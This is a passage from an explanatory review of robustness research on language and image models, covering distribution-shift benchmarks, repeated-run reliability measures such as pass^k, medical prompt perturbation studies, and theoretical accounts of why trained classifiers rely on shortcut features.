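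Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the quantity of training data can't be the whole explanation, because GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on only about 3 billion. The same comparison is a problem for explanations based on diversity. GloVe's tokens came from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that is surely more varied than BERT's books and Wikipedia articles, yet the models built on GloVe were much more brittle. GloVe gives a word the same numbers in every sentence, whereas BERT learns to represent whole passages, so what a model learns from its corpus must matter as well. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest the pretraining task as another partial explanation.

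So the 2020 results are much stronger evidence that BERT-style pretraining improves robustness than that diverse data does. Later work often cites them for the broader point about diversity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this too, but adds that current models remain vulnerable to many shifts, including very long inputs and conversations with many turns.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

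A model that can't handle an input could at least flag it for a person to handle. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained on SST-2 film reviews could do this. They used a classifier's confidence, the probability it gave to its predicted label, as a sign of how familiar the input was. The unfamiliar inputs came from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and photo captions.

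They set the confidence threshold to catch 95% of the unfamiliar inputs, then measured the share of ordinary film reviews it wrongly flagged. Flagging inputs at random would give a false-alarm rate of 95%.

| Classifier | Average false-alarm rate | Chance of ranking an unfamiliar input as less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 88.4% | 54.2% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| BERT Base | 33.0% | 88.1% |
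| BERT Large | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 43.0% | 88.7% |

The last column gives the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen review, so guessing scores 50%. Pretraining clearly helped, but RoBERTa, which was trained on a larger and more varied corpus than BERT, showed no clear further gain and had a higher false-alarm rate. Even BERT Large would flag about 305 of every 1,000 ordinary reviews as unfamiliar, which is too many for most uses.

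The test is also fairly easy in one respect, because none of the unfamiliar inputs were film reviews. It doesn't show whether a classifier could detect which film reviews from a new website it would misclassify.

### Noise in the training labels

In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) tested ten of the same models and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They reversed a share of the labels in the training data, so that some favourable film reviews were labelled negative, and left the test data unchanged. With 30% of the labels reversed, the best Transformer score in their main comparison fell from 94.3% to 80.4%, while the best LSTM score fell only from 86.3% to 82.9%.

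The two studies are compatible, because a model could handle one kind of change well and the other badly. Hendrycks and colleagues changed the text given to a model after training, and Mishra and colleagues corrupted its training data.

The measurements also have problems. Mishra and colleagues scored robustness by dividing the change in the share of reversed labels by the resulting change in accuracy, so a classifier whose accuracy hardly moves from 50% would get an excellent score. One table lists RoBERTa's accuracy with 30% of labels reversed as 88.7%, the highest of all ten models, but another lists it as 69.8%. The experiment is a reasonable warning that pretraining doesn't protect against every kind of bad data, but its ranking of the models is unreliable.

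### The same kind of questions about other texts

Hendrycks and colleagues reused existing datasets, so they could not control how the datasets' makers had collected the texts and questions. Miller and colleagues instead collected new questions to test SQuAD models, and changed only the source of the passages. They took passages from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and matched their lengths to SQuAD's. Online workers then wrote the questions for the same pay as SQuAD's original workers and under nearly the same instructions.

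The models did only slightly worse on the new Wikipedia questions than on the old test, and their ranking barely changed. If developers had tuned their models to the old test over years of competition, scores should have dropped much more on new questions of the same kind. On the other three sources, F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points (New York Times), 14.0 points (Reddit) and 17.4 points (Amazon).

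Some of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set, after practising on 500. The table compares their results with those of a few of the models.

| | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with added components | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
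| Jenga | 82.8 | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because the same procedure produced both sets. People lost 0.3 points, while BERT Large lost 10.0 and BiDAF lost 20.3, so the Amazon questions were not much harder for someone who understood them. Miller and colleagues also checked whether the new sets had different types of answers, sentence structures or reasoning, and found that these differences explained little of the drop. This is some of the best evidence that models are brittle on text that nobody designed to make them fail, although it concerns models from 2020 and earlier.

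### Effective robustness, with an example

BERT Large lost fewer points than BiDAF on Amazon, but it was also better on SQuAD. To separate robustness from general ability, researchers plot each model's score on the shifted data against its in-distribution score and fit a line through the points. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line.

Take the last four models in the table. The best-fitting straight line through their SQuAD and Amazon scores is roughly

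predicted Amazon score = 1.59 × SQuAD score − 67

XLNet-123 and XLNet had almost the same SQuAD score but fall on opposite sides of the line. XLNet-123 scored 94.9 on SQuAD, so the line predicts 83.9 on Amazon. It scored 85.7, so its effective robustness is +1.8 points. For XLNet, the line predicts 84.2 on Amazon. It scored 81.7, so its effective robustness is −2.5 points.

These results depend on the shape of the fitted line, however. Gaining a point is harder near 100 than near 50, so a straight line often fits poorly at the top. Researchers usually convert each score a, written as a fraction, to log(a / (1 − a)) before fitting, then convert the prediction back. With the same four models, this method predicts 85.7 for XLNet-123, exactly what it scored, so its apparent robustness came from using a straight line. XLNet now falls 4.4 points short instead of 2.5. Four models are too few for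 a reliable estimate, and both XLNet models lie beyond the range of the fit, but the choice of line matters even with a hundred models whenever the differences are small.

Miller and colleagues found that each extra F1 point a model scored on SQuAD was associated with about 1.36 extra points on questions about Amazon reviews. Better models therefore tend to have smaller gaps between the two scores, even if their developers did nothing to improve robustness. People scored well above what the models' trend would predict from their SQuAD score.

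Their detailed results also allow a rough check on the effect of pretraining. An ensemble called MARS, submitted a few months before BERT came out, got 84.0% of SQuAD answers exactly right and 59.5% on Amazon. Two versions of BERT Large got 84.3% on SQuAD but 64.8% and 66.6% on Amazon. So pretraining like BERT's does seem to improve accuracy on Amazon even when accuracy on SQuAD is about the same.

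The same check gives less support to the idea that diverse training data improves robustness. SpanBERT, which was pretrained on the same text as BERT, answered 88.8% of questions exactly right on SQuAD and 70.6% on Amazon. XLNet-123, based on a model pretrained on a far broader corpus, scored 89.6% and 72.2%. Its lead on Amazon is only slightly larger than we would expect from its lead on SQuAD, and its lead on Reddit was half a point. The check covers only a handful of models that differ in many ways, so it is suggestive at best.

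Fine-tuning on more varied data had mixed results. Miller and colleagues tested entries from a competition in which models trained on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD. The best entry, Delphi, matched XLNet-123 on SQuAD at 89.6% and beat it by 3.5 points on Amazon, with 75.7%. Many other entries showed little or no gain in robustness.

### Later comparisons

Awadalla and colleagues extended this approach to models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, using SQuAD as the in-distribution test and 15 other question-answering datasets as the shifted tests. Among fine-tuned models, neither the network's design nor its size made much difference to effective robustness. Two training methods intended to improve robustness didn't help either.

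The main exception was models that answered from a prompt, with or without solved examples, which lay well above the line. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Fine-tuning on more examples, from 16 up to 1,024, reduced the effective robustness of GPT-style models. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) had found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Pretrained classifiers rose above the line partway through fine-tuning, and further if their pretraining data was larger and more diverse, but they had lost most of this advantage by the end.

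Other researchers built harder collections of shifted text. GLUE-X tests language models on out-of-distribution data, and *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) describes it as an early attempt at a unified benchmark of this kind. BOSS covers five tasks, including sentiment, toxicity and question answering. Each task has one large in-distribution dataset and three shifted ones, according to *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). One of the shifted datasets for natural language inference consists of examples written to be difficult for models, and GPT-3 helped produce another. Low scores on these two may reflect the difficulty of the examples as much as the change of source. On BOSS too, models with higher in-distribution scores tended to do better on the shifted data, according to *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*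 (2024).

In a larger comparison, *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved copies of models at different points in training. It compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to nine tests of knowledge and common sense. For models with the same pretraining data, the two losses followed a single curve. Changing the pretraining corpus moved this curve a lot, while changing model size hardly moved it, and even switching from a Transformer to Mamba, a very different design, moved it only slightly.

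This is stronger evidence than the contrast between BERT and RoBERTa because the researchers could change the corpus while keeping the design fixed. But it shows only that the choice of data matters, not that diverse data is better. The main models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained from scratch had only about 420 million parameters, and the study had no matched pairs of in-distribution and shifted tests. A later section covers experiments that vary the diversity of the corpus.

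### When the training data is unknown

Measuring effective robustness requires knowing which test is in-distribution. This was simple when all the models had been trained on SQuAD, but it becomes a problem when models are trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed this with image classifiers.

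One study compared classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with classifiers trained on captioned photographs from the YFCC collection. Each group looked more robust when the in-distribution test came from the other group's data source. A model scores lower on an unfamiliar in-distribution test, so the line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on shifted data predicts a lower score on the shifted data, and the model's actual score there seems surprisingly good.

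To correct for this, Shi and colleagues predicted the shifted score from both in-distribution tests. Models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points when the prediction used ImageNet alone and 0.0 when it used both tests. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) cites earlier work that traced the robustness of CLIP, OpenAI's model of images and text, mainly to its diverse training data. If the gain disappears under a fairer comparison, there is less robustness to attribute to diversity. Diverse data could still raise accuracy on shifted images by raising accuracy on both ordinary tests, which would be useful even if it didn't count as effective robustness.

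The benefit of pretraining can also depend on the shift. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) tested 55 pretrained image models. Some had substantial effective robustness on sketches of ImageNet objects, but none had more than 1.8 points on a new collection of ordinary photographs.

The same problem may affect the prompted language models that Awadalla and colleagues tested. Fine-tuned models had learned SQuAD's conventions, such as how long an answer should be, which raised their SQuAD scores but didn't help much on other datasets. Prompted models hadn't learned these conventions, so they may be above the line partly because SQuAD was treated as in-distribution for both kinds of model. Awadalla and colleagues also note that the model designs they compared had different pretraining corpora.

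Outsiders can't apply the correction to most leading models in 2026, because it requires knowing what data each model was trained on. They also can't be sure that the shifted test differs from that data. *aiXamine* (2025), a collection of safety tests for language models, counts sentences as out-of-distribution if they contain old-fashioned words such as "doth" in place of "do". If a model was trained on Shakespeare and the King James Bible, its training data included many such words.

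Contamination can make a model look more or less robust than it is. A model whose corpus contains the SQuAD questions but not the Amazon ones will score too high on SQuAD and look brittle, while one whose corpus contains only the Amazon questions will look robust. Miller and colleagues came across three models on the leaderboard that scored suspiciously well on SQuAD's public development set compared with its test set. Their makers had trained them on the development set. The mismatch was visible only because SQuAD's makers had never published the test set.

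## Failures on easy tasks and in professional use

People who use a model at work often need more than a good average score, because they may send it many similar simple requests and act on each answer without checking it. Researchers can test how reliable a model is under these conditions by repeating questions, varying them slightly and using text like that of real users.

### Humanity's First Exam

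*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) collects 544 prompts that most people can answer in a minute or two, whereas many benchmark makers look for questions that only specialists can answer. The prompts cover 20 basic skills, such as counting objects, sorting lists and following formatting instructions. Of the 544, 316 include an image and 228 are text only.

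The prompts form 136 families. Each family has one original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that test the same skill but have different right answers. In one family, every prompt shows a picture of coloured lettering. The seed asks for the colour of the second letter in each word, and the variants ask about the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant.

The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. Each variant also had to make some model fail. Four people then tried every seed without a calculator or search engine, and the researchers dropped a seed's whole family if fewer than three people solved it. They removed another 115 families after checking for problems such as ambiguous images and wrong official answers.

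Because of this selection, the scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so nobody chose the prompts to defeat those models in particular. But the newer models may share weaknesses with older ones.

### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times on every model. They then estimated the chance that at least one of four runs is right, written pass@4, and the chance that all four are right, written pass^4. If c of the six runs were correct,

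pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a, and it is zero when a is smaller than b. A model with five correct runs out of six gets a pass@4 of 100% but a pass^4 of 5/15, or 33%. The strictest measure, family pass^4, estimates the chance of getting all 16 runs right by multiplying the pass^4 values of the four prompts in a family.

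Small error rates matter much more under the strict measures. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, and its errors are independent.

| Requirement | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| One run right | 0.97 | 97% |
| At least one of four runs right | 1 − 0.03⁴ | 99.9999% |
| All four runs right | 0.97⁴ | 88.5% |
| All 16 runs right | 0.97¹⁶ | 61.4% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, much like the model in this example, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8%, compared with 61.4% in the example. Their average was higher because their mistakes cluster on certain prompts. If a model always failed a random 3% of the prompts and always solved the rest, it would pass about 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the families.

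The next table gives results for those five models and two others, in percent.

| Model | Single try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
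| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost the same, so nearly all its errors come from about 11 prompts it gets wrong every time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts a model never solved, and the rest from prompts it solved only on some runs.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since the models got at least one of the 16 runs right in nearly every family. This is a weak test of ability, because a model that always solves three prompts in a family and never solves the fourth would pass, even though more attempts at the fourth would not help. GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors look more like repeated failures on particular prompts than like inconsistency.

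Failures tended to fall on one version of a task. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts had 11 failures in total. Since several models failed on the same prompt, chance is an unlikely explanation. This could be brittleness, but the variant might also be harder for everyone, including people, whom the researchers tested only on the seed prompts.

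People also do less well on the benchmark than its name suggests. On the seeds in the final test, individual raters were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. But people and models find different tasks hard. In the larger set of candidate seeds, people did best on vision tasks and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, while models did the reverse.

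### What the models get wrong

About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Images accompany 58% of the prompts, so many errors would involve images even if models handled them as well as text. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned a cause to one failed response for each model and prompt, and a second model chose the same cause in 84% of cases.

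In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a problem, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle after someone had changed its key condition. These errors were less common than misread images, but they are more relevant here because misreading an image reveals little about shortcuts in text. They are cases of overstability and fit the earlier evidence that models do better on common tasks than on uncommon ones. But they occurred in fewer than 1% of all runs, even though the researchers had chosen difficult prompts.

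More reasoning helped mainly with text and symbols. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 on mathematical and rule-following tasks rose from 55.1% at low reasoning effort to 97.5% at high effort, but on vision tasks it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Some models gained almost nothing overall, including Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest setting.

### Medical exam questions without the usual answer

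Language models do very well on medical exam questions, but doctors don't get a list of diagnoses to choose from. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still do well when the expected answer is missing. The researchers took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, using a chain of thought.

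All six models did worse on the altered questions, by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the least, from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini dropped from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B dropped the most, from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should score the same on both versions, and that the drop is therefore evidence of pattern matching.

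That doesn't quite follow, because a test-taker can answer the original questions by finding the best option, but has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong to answer the altered ones. This is harder when a question asks for the "most appropriate" treatment and the second-best choice is reasonable. The study has no scores from doctors on the altered questions. Models may also choose "none of the other answers" less often because it is seldom correct in exams. That would be a shortcut too, but a different one from recognizing a familiar answer. Researchers could distinguish the two by keeping the correct answer and replacing a wrong one with "none of the other answers".

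Some of the figures are also unreliable. The study's text and table give different losses for three of the models, and the ends of the published confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/74, which suggests they come from 74 questions instead of 68. The large loss for Llama-3.3-70B is not in doubt. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the two trained to reason lost much less than Llama did, so these results don't show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

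### Typing errors and tone in patients' messages

Patients' messages are often less tidy than exam questions. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied whether medically irrelevant details change a model's advice. They used 61 cases that combined a cancer patient's summary with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions that depend on a patient's sex.

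The researchers altered each case in nine ways, such as adding typos or extra spaces, swapping the patient's gender, or making the language more uncertain or colourful. They then asked four models whether the patient should manage the problem at home, visit a clinic, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

The table shows the effect on advice about managing at home, averaged over the models and both sets of cases. The figures are percentage-point differences from the results for unaltered messages.

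| Change to the message | Change in advice | Reduced care |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage, but in the paper that range seems to refer to how often the advice changed. The separate measure of reduced care rose by less, and for typing errors the rise was not statistically significant. Typing errors and colourful language both made advice less stable, but only colourful language clearly shifted it towards less care. Gourabathina and colleagues also found about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients after adding extra spaces.

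The spaces and typing errors are the clearest evidence of brittleness, because the researchers added them by fixed rules. The changes in tone are weaker evidence, because Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages, and a more dramatic message could make the same symptoms sound more or less serious. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a related collection for comparing models with clinicians, also notes that some forms of a case may hide or play down clinical information.

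According to MIT News, follow-up work by the same team found that these changes did not affect human clinicians' accuracy. The four models in the original study were GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, had already deployed GPT-4 to help with messages to patients, so the weakness mattered in practice at the time. All four models are now old, and the study doesn't show how much of the weakness remains in current models.

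### Agents that repeat the same task

An agent has more chances to go wrong than a model that gives a single answer, because it works in several steps and uses software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents based on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

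They measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails with the formula

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if four of them do, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency was low for all the models, so an agent that had solved a task once often failed when it tried again. This happened even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever the settings allowed it.

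The agents also had trouble when GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five casual versions, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, although the newest generally did somewhat better. Simulated tool failures and changes to data formats did little harm to most models, perhaps because the tests covered only a few of the changes that agents meet in practice.

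Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness to such changes, and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, despite large gains in task accuracy.

The consistency measure makes progress look slower than it might seem to a user, because an agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. If an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 50% on every task, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although the agent has become more useful. This may also help explain why small models often scored as well as large ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Pass^k avoids the problem because it gives credit only for success.

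The newest models in this study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and later models may have improved faster. On Humanity's First Exam, family pass^4 rose from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not on the panel used to choose the prompts, to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The exam consists of single questions, so the gain may not carry over to tasks with many steps.

### The same question every day

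Answers can also change from one day to the next. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some of these questions were simple and factual, and others concerned contested topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

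The chatbots answered many questions accurately and reliably, and on some of the more sensitive topics none repeated the central false claim. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer at all. More often, chatbots presented outdated information as current, or rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

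An answer that is outdated because the correct answer has changed reflects a label shift, not brittleness. Day-to-day changes in a chatbot's answers are also hard to trace to the model, because the company may have updated the chatbot or its search results may be different. Repeated runs within a short period, as in the agent study, give better evidence about the model.

### Easy failures and the mathematics of 2026

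Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures on easy tasks with the mathematical results of 2026. That year, AI systems produced computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

These results rule out the view that models only repeat their training data, since the data contained no proof of an open problem. Models may still mostly combine known methods in new ways, as much human mathematics does.

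Failures on easy tasks suggest that high capability does not guarantee reliability. More capable models were usually more reliable on Humanity's First Exam, but the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon did better than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, and even the best model failed some prompts every time.

Discovery also requires less reliability than everyday use. A system searching for a proof needs to succeed only once, and a computer can reject the failed attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of finding at least one proof in 500 attempts is 99.3%. A patient who asks whether to see a doctor gets one answer and usually has no way to check it. A system can therefore do very well on pass@k, which describes the first situation, and badly on pass^k, which describes the second.

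The contrast is narrower than it first appears, because most errors on Humanity's First Exam involved images, while the mathematics mainly involved text and symbols. On the exam's mathematical and rule-following tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 was 98.3%. The working conditions may also have differed, since Kelly and colleagues allowed no tools and only one turn per prompt. To measure the gap between capability and reliability properly, researchers would have to give the same system both kinds of task, with the same tools and amount of computation.

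## Why training settles on shortcuts

Some shortcuts improve accuracy on the training data. Suppose a classifier can work out the reviewer's opinion in only 90% of film reviews. In the rest, going by the director's name is more accurate than guessing, so the most accurate classifier for that collection uses the name as well. A model's reliance on a shortcut is harder to explain when another feature already determines the right answer. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied this case in linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results.

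### One training step, worked through

In a simple example, 1,000 film reviews are labelled +1 for praise or −1 for criticism. The true feature, the reviewer's opinion, always equals the label. The shortcut, the director's name, has the value +2 or −2. Its sign matches the label in a share p of the reviews and is reversed in the rest, which are the exceptions. The shortcut is easier to learn because its values are larger in magnitude.

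A logistic classifier computes

score = w₁ × true feature + w₂ × shortcut

and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Both weights start at zero, so at first the classifier gives each label a probability of ½. Each step of gradient descent adds to each weight the average, over all examples, of

(1 − probability of the right label) × label × feature value

multiplied by a step size, which is 1 here. After one step, w₁ = ½ × 1 = 0.5, and w₂ = ½ × 2 × [p − (1 − p)] = 2p − 1.

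The last two columns below give the score multiplied by the label, so a positive number means a right answer.

| p | Weight of true feature | Weight of shortcut | Ordinary reviews | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At p = 0.9, an exception scores 0.5 − 2 × 0.8 = −1.1, so the classifier gets it wrong even though the true feature was available and never misleading. At p = 0.6, it gets the exceptions right. The threshold between these outcomes is p = 0.625. For a shortcut of value B, the threshold is ½ + 1/(2B²). If the name were no easier to pick up than the opinion (B = 1), the threshold would be 1, so the classifier would get the exceptions right after one step however strong the correlation.

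A million reviews with the same p would give the same weights as a thousand, because the step depends only on the average. Adding reviews that break the link between name and opinion helps. If the data starts with 900 ordinary reviews and 100 exceptions, adding more than 440 exceptions brings p below 0.625. If the new reviews have no link between name and opinion, it takes more than 2,200 of them, because half still fit the shortcut.

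### Why the shortcut fades slowly

Longer training can correct the mistake. With p = 0.9, the classifier gets the exceptions right after nine steps, when the weights are about 1.52 and 0.75. But it still relies on the name. If the shortcut's value rose from 2 to 3 in new data, an exception would score 1.52 − 2.26 = −0.74, and the classifier would get it wrong again.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect of unequal group sizes a statistical skew. They proved that the shortcut's contribution, relative to the true feature's, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t over training time t. At that rate, increasing training from a thousand steps to a million halves it. A stronger correlation between the shortcut and the label leaves a larger contribution. The proof covers linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, in which the true feature determines the label and the shortcut has only two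 values in training.

They also tested the effect in neural networks. They began with two copies of each image, one with the shortcut matching the label and one with it reversed. Then they duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. The duplicates contained no new information, yet networks trained with them relied more on the shortcut.

A related explanation is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In the film example, the classifier gives the right label of an ordinary review a probability of 0.89 after one step, so that review's influence on the next step falls from 0.5 to 0.11. Ordinary reviews make up 90% of the data and also strengthen the true feature, so its weight grows by only 0.17 in the second step, compared with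 0.5 in the first.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal version. Let s₁ be the strength of one feature in the data and z₂ the trained model's response to another. The stronger feature starves the other if

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

The paper proves that, when two interacting features have unequal strength, strengthening the first weakens what the model learns about the second. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is practically a linear function of its parameters.

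Starvation isn't always harmful. If the dominant feature also works on new data, it can keep the model from learning accidental patterns.

### Fitting the exceptions without learning the rule

With enough training, the film classifier would stop using the name. When a linear classifier can fit the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin (its score multiplied by its label) of at least 1. For the film reviews, those weights are 1 for the opinion and 0 for the name. So something else must explain any reliance on the name that lasts through long training.

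Nagarajan and colleagues found one reason, which they call a geometric skew. In real data, the true feature is rarely a single clean number. When they trained linear classifiers on images of handwritten digits, separating more images took larger weights, perhaps because larger collections include more unusual examples. The shortcut fails on only a few examples, so small weights are enough to fit them. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the shortcut for the majority and fits the exceptions separately.

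Let R be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed to fit all the data without the shortcut. A theorem gives a lower bound of 1 − 2√R on the weight of a shortcut of value 1. If R is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, and reversing the shortcut lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 would be misclassified. The theorem takes the growth of the weights as an observed fact and doesn't explain it.

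*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes reliance on the shortcut to random noise. The researchers used the film example with a shortcut of value 10 and added 298 random numbers to each example. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with p = 0.9. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but its accuracy on test data with p = 0.1 stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

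The classifier had memorized the exceptions by their noise. Suppose we multiply the noise of each of the 100 or so exceptions by its label, add up the results, and use the sum as weights. Each exception gains about 298 points on average, because its own noise is part of the sum. Any other example gains about zero, give or take 173. Suitably scaled down, these weights make the classifier get the exceptions right without getting the other examples wrong. They don't help with new exceptions, whose noise is different, and the classifier got only about 30% of those right.

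Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the true feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the shortcut's value is large enough, and there are enough noise dimensions relative to the number of exceptions. This can happen even when the classifier has fewer parameters than training examples. Unlike in the film example, collecting more data with the same p could help, because there would eventually be too many exceptions for the classifier to memorize using the noise.

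If large margins cause the problem, discouraging them should reduce it. Puli and colleagues changed the loss so that training pushes all examples towards the same margin. They tested this on online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, which they grouped by label and by mention of a particular identity. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 60.1% with ordinary training to between 67.8% and 69.9%, depending on the version of the loss.

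*Gradient Starvation* proposed one of these versions but explains differently why it works. Puli and colleagues point out that a key assumption of that explanation fails in their linear task, although the remedy still works there. The success of a remedy therefore doesn't establish which theory is right.

### Simple features and complex ones

The features so far were equally simple, but the shortcut is often simpler than the true feature. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature. One cut is enough if all positive examples have high values and all negative ones have low values, but the classifier needs two if one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides.

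When two features each predict the label perfectly, a network with one hidden layer provably relies almost entirely on the simpler one, which separates the classes with a single cut. This holds even if the gap between the classes is much smaller in that feature. The proof covers one artificial dataset and a particular way of setting the initial weights.

Researchers shuffled one feature at a time between examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the accuracy of several types of network to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect. One large network relied on a single simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones. In another test, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, and either part was enough to tell the classes apart. The networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy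 when trained on the photographs alone.

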